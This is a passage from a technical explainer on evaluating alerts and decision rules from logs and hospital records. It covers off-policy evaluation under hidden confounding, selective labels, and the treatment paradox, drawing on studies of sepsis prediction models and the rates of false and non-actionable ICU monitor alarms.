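The tone of the calls is a hidden confounder, something that affects both the action and the result but is missing from the log. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that logs almost always have this problem when nobody knows the rule behind the decisions. Clinicians act on what they see and hear at the bedside, and little of that reaches the record. Automated alerts have an advantage because the decision to alert depends only on the system's inputs, and a developer can store all of them. But Namkoong and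 colleagues point out that even automated systems at technology firms depend on features that nobody logs. Whether a nurse responds to the alert is also a human decision, so it can depend on things missing from the log.

### Results that leave out the direct cost

An estimator can only average recorded outcomes. If the log records only complaints, the estimated harm of the new rule is 150 complaints. That estimate leaves out the other 850 people the rule interrupts, although some of them were in a meeting or asleep.

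A developer can repair part of this afterwards. They can work out from the log how often any new rule would act and, if they believe every message does the same harm c, subtract c for each one. Messaging everybody does 1,000c of harm, compared with 200c under the old rule. This method fails if the harm varies with the situation, as it surely does for interruptions. A rule that sends more of its messages at night would get the same penalty as one that sends the same number at lunchtime. The log would need some measure of the harm to each person, such as how long they took to get back to what they were doing.

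### Long sequences

Most assistants and alert systems make repeated decisions about the same person, and early actions change what comes later. A user who gets a message on Monday may fix the bill, mute the assistant, or have less patience for a second message on Tuesday. The old rule rarely sent messages on consecutive days, so the Tuesday messages in its log mostly went to people who got none on Monday. Treating each day as a separate case would use their reactions to predict those of people who had already received a message the day before.

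Per-decision importance sampling, which Tang and colleagues recommend for such data, weights each result by the whole series of choices that led up to it. If h is everything in the log up to a given decision, then

weight at step t = [π(a₁ | h₁) / μ(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)]

The estimate multiplies each step's result by that step's weight, adds up the weighted results for each person and averages over people. If the old rule messages with probability 0.2 each day and the new one always does, a complaint from someone messaged every day so far has a weight of 5 on day one, 25 on day two and 125 on day three. Each weight multiplies the probability ratios only up to its own step, which keeps the noise of later ratios out of earlier results.

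The weights grow because matching sequences become rare. Under the old rule, one user in 3,125 gets a message five days running, and one in nearly ten million gets one ten days running. A log of 100,000 users would contain about 32 five-day sequences and almost certainly no ten-day ones. Small changes to the rule are easier to evaluate. If the new rule raises the daily probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the largest possible weight after ten days is about 58. In simulations of medical treatment, Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap between the policies became a problem beyond ten steps.

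### A replay that preferred the worse policy

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built a simulated hospital where they could check their estimates against the true results. Its patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and four vital signs are tracked (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose). At each step, doctors can use antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs, a ventilator or any combination. A patient goes home, scoring +1, when all four signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. A patient dies, scoring −1, if three signs are abnormal at once. A patient still in hospital after 20 steps scores 0.

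The doctors in the simulation follow the best possible policy, except that they choose at random 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 simulated patients, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and trained a new policy on what remained. They evaluated it in two standard ways. The first, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which reduces noise but adds some bias. The second uses the records to build a model of how patients change, then runs the new policy in that model. They repeated this 100 times, and then did it again with nothing deleted.

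| Average score | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New policy, weighted sampling on the training patients | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| New policy, weighted sampling on other patients | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| New policy, run inside the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| New policy, true score | −0.27 | −0.19 |

With the two items hidden, both methods rated the new policy above the doctors when they used the patients it had trained on, although it was much worse. Weighted sampling on fresh patients rated the two about equally, but its estimate ranged from −0.92 to 0.99 across repeats, almost the whole scale. An analyst who saw that range would at least know that the data were inconclusive. The model's estimates are more dangerous because they were consistently wrong, ranging only from 0.57 to 0.96.

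The missing glucose data was part of the cause. In the records, patients whose three visible signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, so the new policy learned to stop treatment at that point, even for patients whose glucose was dangerously low. But even when everything was visible, two of the three estimates were far too high and the third was a little too high. Oberst and Sontag list small samples and the larger number of patient states (1,440 instead of 144) as other possible causes, and say they can't tell how much each contributed.

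The paper proposes using replay to choose which charts a doctor should read. For each past patient, the method works out which chance events would fit what happened, keeps them fixed, and reruns the patient's case under the new policy. The average over these reruns was about as optimistic as the model's estimate. But the reruns picked out the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived. A doctor who read those charts could notice the low glucose and see why the model was wrong.

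Estimating what would have happened to one patient under a different action requires an assumption that no data can test, because many mechanisms could produce the same log but imply different outcomes for individual patients. Oberst and Sontag assume that a different action changes a patient's outcome only if it makes the new outcome more likely relative to the old one. They prove that with two actions and two outcomes, under this assumption, an action that helps on average never harms anyone. If a hospital used the method to evaluate its alerts, it would find no harm to outcomes in any group of similar patients whom the alerts help on average, even if the alerts had harmed some of them.

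### Hidden reasons in long sequences

Namkoong and colleagues show how badly hidden confounding can mislead an evaluation when it affects every decision. In their simplest example, the actions have no effect on the outcome. A hidden coin flip determines whether the outcome is good or bad, and it also makes the old rule more likely to act at every step if the outcome will be good. They measure the strength of this link with Γ, the largest factor by which a hidden variable can multiply the odds of acting. With Γ = 4, the old rule acts with probability 2/3 when the outcome will be good and 1/3 when it will be bad.

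Half of all cases turn out well under any policy. But among cases where the old rule acted every time, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by 2 to 1 after one decision, 4 to 1 after two and 32 to 1 after five. Even with unlimited data, replaying five decisions would give estimates of 97% good outcomes for always acting and 3% for never acting. A developer would conclude that the system should always act, even though acting doesn't affect the outcome.

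They also simulated a more realistic choice between two ways of helping children with autism who speak very little. One policy gives every child a speech-generating device from the start. The other starts with a therapist and adds the device at week 12 if progress is slow. In the simulated records, clinicians tended to give the device at week 12 to children they expected to benefit, for reasons nobody wrote down. With Γ = 2, the standard estimate ranked the second policy above the first, although the first was better.

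Namkoong and colleagues show how to calculate worst-case limits when hidden reasons affect only one decision in the sequence. They tested the method on Oberst and Sontag's simulator, with a hidden factor that influenced only the first decision about antibiotics. The true Γ was 5, and the limits showed that giving antibiotics at once was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder calculation no longer supported that conclusion at 1.75. Γ can't be estimated from the log, so somebody has to choose a plausible value by asking the people who made the decisions. The restriction to one decision could suit a single call to a relative, but it doesn't suit a ward where nurses decide many times a night whether to respond.

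### Labels that appear only after one choice

Lenders, employers and courts have a similar problem, known as selective labels. Lenders find out whether an applicant repays only if they make the loan, employers see how well a person works only if they hire them, and courts see whether a defendant offends before trial only if they grant bail. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on cases with observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have offended.

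Alerts differ from loans in which choice hides the answer.

| Decision | What the evaluator wants to know | Choice that shows it | Choice that hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Would the applicant repay? | Lend | Refuse |
| Bail | Would the person offend if released? | Release | Detain |
| Assistant's offer | Would the user accept it? | Offer | Stay silent |
| Assistant's offer | Would the user manage without it? | Stay silent | Offer |
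| Hospital alert | Would the patient do well without it? | Stay silent | Alert |

To check its refusals, a lender has to make some loans it expects to lose money on, and a hospital checking its alerts has to withhold some for patients it believes are in danger. Bail belongs with the hospital alert because detention is itself the intervention. The assistant appears twice because offering help shows whether the user wants it but makes it impossible to see whether they needed it.

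Computer scientists study the lender's side of the problem as "apple tasting". A learner sees a series of apples and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, a spam filter whose users often never check the messages it removes.

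Learning is harder here than with full feedback because a wrong "discard" rule can go undetected for a long time. Suppose a learner with full feedback would wrongly discard at most m good apples before getting the rule right. A learner that gets feedback only by tasting can taste a fraction p of the apples it would otherwise discard. It then discards about 1/p good apples before discovering each error, or m/p in total, and wastes up to pT tastings over T apples. The sum is smallest when p = √(m/T), where it equals 2√(mT). For 10,000 apples and m = 1, that is 200 mistakes, compared with one under full feedback. Helmbold and colleagues proved a bound of this form, with one more term for the rotten apples that a learner with full feedback would taste.

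Raman and colleagues prove that if some rule in the learner's repertoire is always right, there are only three possibilities for the worst-case number of mistakes over T rounds. It stays constant, grows with the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T, in which case the learner never really learns. The square-root case doesn't exist with full feedback. The repertoire determines which case applies. If there are infinitely many kinds of apple and exactly one is good, the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square root of T. If exactly one is bad, the learner makes at most one mistake, because it can taste everything until it finds the bad kind.

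*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the order of its cases, as a company does when it picks which applicants to interview next. The number of mistakes can then follow one of four rates: constant, growing but at most logarithmic, roughly the square root of the number of cases, or proportional to it. Choosing the order can greatly reduce mistakes in some problems, but in others they still grow at roughly the square-root rate. A hospital can't choose the order in which its patients deteriorate.

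When these results are applied to alerts, the roles are swapped, and staying silent counts as tasting. With 10,000 patients and m = 1, the hospital in the calculation above would withhold about one alert in a hundred at random. The theory counts every mistake equally, but a patient collapsing without an alert is much worse than a needless alert, so a hospital would want to withhold far fewer and would learn more slowly. Wei's results also suggest that exploring may stop being worthwhile. In a simplified problem where all applicants look alike, a decision-maker who discounts the future does best to stop accepting people altogether after enough bad results, whereas one who cares only about the long-run average should always keep some chance of accepting.

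### When decisions also change the population

Decisions can change the people they apply to. Borrowers adjust their finances to get a loan, and users who receive many needless messages may stop reading them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model on the results of earlier decisions while borrowers change in response to the model.

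They first show that a fixed threshold can ruin retraining even if the population doesn't react. In their example every applicant has the good outcome, but the first model gives high scores only to a group that makes up 10% of them. The accepted applicants all do well, so retraining makes the model more confident in its original scoring pattern, and it keeps rejecting the other 90%. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have produced a model that accepts everyone.

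Valdrighi and colleagues deal with this by assuming a range for each rejected person's chance of a good outcome and training against the worst case in that range. The ranges come from an assumption about how quickly that chance can change between similar people. Across 400 rounds of simulated lending, this method came closer than any of the others to the result with full information. The doubly robust method performed very poorly, perhaps because thresholds violate its assumptions. But nobody can estimate from accepted applicants alone how quickly the chance changes. The main experiments used the true value, and a further one estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

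Liu and colleagues ask how much one can conclude without assuming anything about who was selected. They study the trade-off between a model's accuracy for two groups of people and its fairness between them. When accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal rates of acceptance, they can sometimes construct a model that is more accurate for both groups than the current one and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. So one can sometimes be sure that one rule is better than another without knowing the error rate of either. Calculating the trade-off exactly requires the same two conditions as inverse propensity weighting: selection must depend only on recorded characteristics, and every kind of person must have some chance of selection.

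### What a log must contain

For an honest replay, the log needs a row for every decision opportunity, including those where nothing happened. Tang and colleagues list the minimum contents. Applied to one of the silent users in the phone-bill example, with direct costs added, a row might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | New phone bill, Tuesday 18:40 |
| What the system could see | This bill, the previous 12 bills, two messages already sent this month |
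| Permitted actions | Stay silent or send a message |
| Probability of a message | 0.2 |
| Choice | Stay silent |
| User's reaction | None |
| Outcome after 14 days | User noticed the error and got a refund |
| Source of the outcome | The phone company's refund record |
| Direct cost to the user | No interruption, 25 minutes on the phone to the company |

The source of outcome data matters because outcomes must be measured the same way whether or not the assistant sends a message. If the assistant learned about refunds only from conversations that began with its own message, users it didn't message would seem never to get refunds.

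Two quick calculations can reveal a bad log. The first is the average weight, which should be about 1. In the example, the weights sum to 200 × 5 = 1,000 across 1,000 users, so the average is 1. The wrong propensity of 0.25 would give 0.8. The second is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It shows how many cases the estimate effectively depends on, here 1,000² / 5,000 = 200. Neither calculation would detect the problem with the support staff who chose by tone of voice, because their 200 messages produce the same weights.

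The remaining requirement is that the old rule chose partly at random. A developer can create propensities by sending some prompts at random, but nobody should do this for the most serious actions. A hospital won't stay silent at random about a patient who appears to be dying, and a chatbot shouldn't call the police at random to see what happens. In such cases the old rule never tried one of the two options, so a replay can't show how that option would have turned out, however carefully the developer logs everything else.

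## Scoring alerts from hospital records

Hospital alerts usually fire at a fixed threshold, so their logs can't support a replay. Researchers tend to go back through patient records instead and check whether the patients with high scores later deteriorated. This check can make a good alert look bad, because treatment may prevent the deterioration the alert predicted. It can also make a useless alert look good if the alert only repeats what the doctors already suspect.

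### How rescues turn into false alarms

Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without a warning system. The system raises alerts on 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Staff respond to every alert, prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations and harm nobody.

In the earlier example of 1,000 alerted patients, an analyst who labels patients by outcome counts the 30 who were rescued as false positives, which changes most standard measures of accuracy.

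| Measure | If nobody had seen the alerts | After staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients who deteriorated (positive predictive value) | 40% | 10% |
| Deteriorating patients who had an alert (sensitivity) | 80% | 50% |
| Patients who stayed well and had no alert (specificity) | 94% | 91% |
| Patients without an alert who stayed well (negative predictive value) | 99% | 99% |

Sensitivity seems to fall although the system flags the same people. The 10 patients it missed deteriorate as before, and they now make up half of the 20 recorded deteriorations. The last row stays the same because the alerts didn't affect patients who weren't flagged.

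If a warning sign prompts treatment that prevents deaths, the sign will predict death less well, and a score based on it will understate the danger to untreated patients. Uffen, van Goor and colleagues (2019) called this the treatment paradox in *Sepsis Scores Underestimate Outcome in Sepsis Patients in the Emergency Department*. They studied qSOFA, a short score for finding infected patients at risk of dying, which its developers had built from the records of patients who received treatment. In the same year, Lenert and colleagues wrote of "prediction decay", the apparent loss of accuracy after a hospital starts acting on a model's predictions. One remedy they discussed was to include the clinicians' interventions in the model.

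### Models that find the patients nobody can help

The mislabelled records also become training data for the next model. For example, suppose an existing alert brings doctors to 100 patients with internal bleeding and 100 in the last stage of an incurable illness, all of whom would otherwise die within a day. The doctors prevent 90 deaths among the bleeding patients and 5 among the others. The recorded death rates are then 10% in the first group and 95% in the second, so a model trained on these records to predict death will give the bleeding patients low scores.

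On those records, the new model will outperform the old alert, which scored both groups alike. If the hospital switches to the new model, its alerts will send doctors mainly to patients they can seldom save, and the doctors may reach the bleeding patients too late.

Logan Ellis and colleagues used records from King's College Hospital in London to illustrate the problem. They tested how well a patient's haemoglobin level and age, each taken alone, predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, while age was a far stronger predictor.

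Age is still a worse alarm than low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat, but they can't change a patient's age. An alarm based on age would send the doctor to the oldest person on the ward every day, whether or not anything had changed. An alarm is useful if responding to it makes a difference, and we can't tell whether it does from a list of who died.

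The comparison doesn't measure how large the distortion is. Logan Ellis and colleagues deliberately kept it simple and did not estimate how many anaemic patients would have died without treatment. Haemoglobin may also have performed poorly for other reasons, such as long-standing anaemia that posed no danger that day.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the distortion could have harmed patients. Researchers had modelled the risk of death from pneumonia to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. Van Geloven and colleagues call this kind of estimate the risk "under current care", and distinguish it from the risk a patient would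 face without the treatment in question.

Adding treatment to the model as a predictor doesn't solve this. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, it estimates a risk of 15%. Changing that input to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%, but that doesn't mean she should stop taking it. People who take the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out. Training the model only on people who don't take the medication would also give her about 11%, because those people are healthier.

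Logan Ellis and colleagues would prefer models that detect when a patient leaves a stable condition, whether or not treatment later averts the harm. Such a model would estimate the patient's underlying state of health from the whole record and prompt a doctor to check on the patient when that state is no longer stable. The researchers report no test of this proposal.

### A model that seems to decay

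*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports a simulation of how far treatment can lower a model's score while the model stays the same. The simulation started with real records and a published model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards. It varied the probability that an alert led to treatment and the probability that treatment worked. When the model flagged a patient who had received no treatment in the records, the simulation added treatment with the first probability. If a patient given this added treatment had deteriorated, the simulation changed the outcome to a good one with the second probability.

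The two measures of accuracy were AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC here is the chance that a patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who did not. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises what share of alerts are correct as the threshold falls to catch more cases. Random guessing gives an area roughly equal to the share of patients who deteriorate.

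| | Original records | Highest simulated treatment and success rates |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.36 | 0.00 |

An AUROC of 0.24 is much worse than guessing. Treatment had prevented the bad outcomes among patients with high scores, so the remaining bad outcomes were mostly among patients with low scores. A hospital that judged the model by this figure might retrain or abandon it, even though its alerts were helping to prevent nearly every deterioration it predicted.

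No real hospital is close to that extreme. Clinicians often don't respond to alerts, and their responses can change treatment without helping patients, as happened in two randomised trials of kidney-injury alerts. The simulation also leaves out harmful responses, which would raise the apparent accuracy again.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses an estimate of how much the system changed the rate of deterioration. Write D for deterioration, A for an alert and E for the change in the deterioration rate that the system caused, which is negative if it helps. Then

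corrected positive predictive value = P(D | A) − E / P(A)

In the 1,000-patient example, 10% of patients had an alert, 10% of those alerted deteriorated, and the system lowered the overall deterioration rate by 3 percentage points. The corrected value is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, as in the first column of the earlier table. The other 60% of alerts were needless, because those patients would have been fine without them. Without the correction, the share of needless alerts would appear to be 90%.

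Finding E is the hard part. Ansari and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the share of patients who receive treatment by the average effect of treatment on them, before and after the hospital introduces the system, and taking the difference. Suppose treatment prevents deterioration in 40% of the patients who get it, and doctors treated 50 of every 1,000 patients before the system and 125 after. They prevented 20 deteriorations per 1,000 patients before and 50 after, so the system accounts for 30.

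The analyst has to estimate the effect of treatment from ordinary records, where doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. If the analyst can't fully adjust for that, treatment will look less effective than it is. With an estimate of 20% instead of 40%, the corrected predictive value would be 25%, and 75% of alerts would seem needless.

The error grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. If an intensive care unit is always full, alerts can't increase the number of patients it takes, so Ansari and colleagues conclude that hidden confounding would have little effect on the correction. But this assumes the bias stays the same after the system arrives, and an alert that changes which patients get the beds could easily change the bias.

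The correction was tested in a simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the system raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, even when a new laboratory test was also prompting more treatment. However, the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see, so the simulation left out the hidden reasons for treatment that make E hard to estimate in a real hospital.

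The correction handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, but many hospital systems update their scores several times an hour. It also assumes that the system has no effect on patients without an alert. That would be wrong if staff took the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe, or left those patients waiting while they answered alerts for others.

### Alerts that repeat what doctors suspect

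When a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture, the order goes into the patient's record. A model that uses such orders, or the antibiotics that follow, can then raise the patient's risk score. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, the prediction counts as correct, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this in a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model updated its score every 20 minutes, and they took each patient's highest score before a cut-off. They first set the cut-off at discharge, then at the moment the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally at the first sign that doctors had begun to act.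 They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, as signs.

| Scores included | AUROC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients who had an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before doctors began to act as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

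In the last row, the model did no better than picking patients at random. The middle row is the usual test of early warning, but it was too lenient here because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had ordered something before the patient met the criteria.

Earlier predictions are also harder because the record contains less. To separate this effect from the use of doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of action, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Much of the fall for Epic's model therefore probably comes from the record containing less, and only part of it from the use of doctors' orders. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said only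 that she suspected some of the data encode clinicians' own suspicions, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic replied that hospitals with other workflows had published evidence that the model improved outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the same version gave doctors a median warning of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

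In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can train on its own records. It does much better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors began to act. In the sepsis cases the model caught, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false by this measure.

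Those figures may be too high for another reason. The study labelled a patient as having sepsis if their organs were failing and doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert about a patient with failing kidneys leads a doctor to order both as a precaution, the patient gets the label and the alert counts as correct. Sepsis that nobody treated doesn't get the label, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed isn't counted as a miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived, but the old version was already raising alerts, so the comparison can't rule out an effect that both versions share.

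Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Over 198,494 visits the AUROC was 0.89. It didn't fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. They conclude that the model lost no significant accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis, which seems too generous given the fall to 0.75. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, the same scores had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.94.

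Judging a model that makes a prediction every few minutes by each patient's highest score makes it look better than it is. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version both ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

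Even a correct warning may come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

Scoring only the predictions made before treatment begins shows whether an alert could have given doctors new information, but it doesn't recover the outcomes that treatment prevented. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, the alert still counts as false. The same AUROC can be too high because the model relies on what doctors have already done, and too low because their treatment worked. Nobody can tell from the AUROC alone how far these two errors cancel.

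### Estimating outcomes without treatment

Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, show how to test predictions of what would happen to patients without treatment, using records in which many of them received it. The analyst ignores everything that happens to a patient after treatment starts, which statisticians call artificial censoring. The patients who remain untreated are usually healthier than those who started treatment, so, as in a log replay, the analyst weights each one by the inverse of their chance of remaining untreated so far.

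Suppose a model uses morning readings to give each of 200 patients a 35% risk of deteriorating by the next day if untreated. By noon, half of them have falling blood pressure, and staff treat most of those patients.

| Condition at noon | Patients | Left untreated | Untreated who deteriorated | Weight | Weighted deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling blood pressure | 100 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
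| Stable | 100 | 90 | 9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| All | 200 | 110 | 21 | | 70 |

The weighted estimate is 70 out of 200, or 35%, exactly as the model predicted. Without the weights, the model seems to overstate the risk badly, because only 21 of the 110 untreated patients (19%) deteriorated.

The analyst can use the same weights in the standard measures of accuracy. To check calibration (whether predicted risks match observed rates), Keogh and Van Geloven sort patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with its weighted rate of bad outcomes. To check discrimination, they compare pairs of patients and measure how often the one who had the bad outcome sooner also had the higher predicted risk. They also weight the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if bad, 0 if good).

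In simulations where its assumptions held, Keogh and Van Geloven's method gave the right answers. Evaluating a correct model of untreated risk only on patients who happened to stay untreated made it seem badly calibrated, and better at ranking patients than it was. When Keogh and Van Geloven deliberately broke the assumptions, their method became biased too, but it was still closer to the truth than the untreated-only evaluation in 58 of 64 comparisons.

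They then applied it to 43,190 people who had joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant, using 30% of the data for testing. Their models put the average three-year risk of death, or of removal from the list because of worsening health, at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted rates were within about 6% of the predictions. The models ranked patients fairly well by risk without a transplant, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly, but ordered only 56% correctly by risk with one. Livers are scarce, so the records contain many seriously ill people who went untreated for a long time.

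*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) presents a newer method that estimates how long each patient would have gone without the bad outcome under a chosen treatment strategy, then applies the ordinary accuracy measures to those estimated times. This is convenient, but it checks predictions partly against the output of another model, and an error in that model will make good predictions look wrong.

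To evaluate alerts, the evaluator first has to decide whether to estimate what would have happened without treatment or without the alert. A patient with an obvious infection might die without antibiotics, but any doctor would have prescribed them without an alert. If the evaluator compares alerts with outcomes under no treatment, an alert for this patient counts as correct even though it was unnecessary. To estimate outcomes without the alert, the evaluator would have to drop patients from the data at their first alert instead of their first treatment. If alerts fire at a fixed threshold, that removes every patient whose score crosses it and leaves no similar patients to reweight.

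Like a log replay, Keogh and Van Geloven's method needs support, which they call positivity, and needs it at every visit. It also needs consistency, meaning that patients who followed the strategy in the records had the outcomes they would have had if someone had assigned it to them. Consistency is plausible for "no transplant" but less clear for "no response", since a response to an alert can be anything from a glance at the chart to a transfer to intensive care. The method also requires exchangeability, meaning that there are no hidden confounders, and the analyst must model the chance of treatment correctly.

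Even if the evaluator only estimates outcomes without treatment, a strict response rule leaves hardly any untreated patients above the threshold. A looser rule leaves some untreated, but often because a nurse checked them, decided they were well enough to go without treatment and didn't record why. Counting each of those patients five times would make the risk without treatment look too low and the alerts look less necessary than they were.

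## Asking experts which alarms were justified

Clinicians can also review individual alarms and judge whether each was justified, which researchers call annotation. They can study the heart tracing, read the notes or watch a video of the room, and so learn much more than they would from a list of which patients deteriorated. Someone first has to define "false alarm", because people use the phrase for three different situations.

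A monitor may sound for a dangerous heart rhythm when the patient is only brushing their teeth, because the movement makes the tracing look like that rhythm. The rhythm may also be real but last only two seconds, in which case no doctor would treat it. Or it may last long enough that the nurse rightly calls a doctor, who gives a drug, but the heart would have recovered without it.

| What "false alarm" can mean | What the annotator needs to know | Can annotation settle it? |
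|---|---|---|
| The signal was wrong | What the patient's body was doing | Nearly always, with good recordings |
| The signal was right but called for nothing | What good care required at that moment | Partly, because guidelines and judgement can be wrong |
| The signal called for action, but the patient would have recovered anyway | What would have happened without the response | No |

All three alarms in the example were unnecessary. An annotator can recognise that the toothbrush caused a false alarm, and can usually recognise that the two-second rhythm didn't need one, but can't tell that the heart in the remaining case would have recovered by itself.

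### Was the signal wrong?

In the classic study, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm and waveform from all 461 adults treated in five San Francisco intensive care units during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

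Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 of the alarms, all of them about heart rhythm, and could not classify 15. Under their protocol, they counted a warning that the heart had stopped as true if blood pressure fell to near zero at the same moment or the notes recorded a cardiac arrest. They counted it as false if blood pressure didn't fall, if any of seven heart tracings showed a beat, or if the oxygen sensor picked up the patient's usual pulse. Pairs of annotators rated 300 alarms twice and agreed on 95% of them. Their kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86.

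The experts judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The false share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly rhythm, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow one. A single patient with a faint tracing produced 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients were false too.

One criterion let annotators count an alarm for a stopped heart as false if it lasted more than a minute and the staff's notes mentioned no collapse. This is reasonable in intensive care, where staff rarely miss a stopped heart. But Drew and colleagues also describe a monitored patient's death, publicised in 2010, in which nobody on the unit recalled hearing the low heart rate alarms.

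Newer figures look very different. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, cite about 820 alarms per intensive care patient per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987, of which 71% were valid and only 15% false. But Drew's patients had about 1,250 alarms each per day if we include the silent messages, and the annotators in San Francisco looked only at rhythm alarms, which monitors get wrong unusually often. The newer figures therefore don't show that monitors have become noisier or more accurate.

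In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, a study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, 95% of heart rate alarms in intensive care were valid, compared with 3% of alarms for less critical rhythm disturbances. Yet only 1% of the heart rate alarms called for any action.

### Did a correct signal call for anything?

The Philadelphia researchers filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in a room. They classified alarms as "valid" and "actionable" and avoided the words "true" and "false". An alarm was valid if it correctly identified the child's physical state. A valid alarm was actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or if it should have but the staff missed or misread it.

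| | Intensive care (1,014 alarms) | General ward (1,431 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal wrong | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| Signal right but called for nothing | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Signal called for action | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Called for action, but the child would have recovered anyway | Unknown | Unknown |

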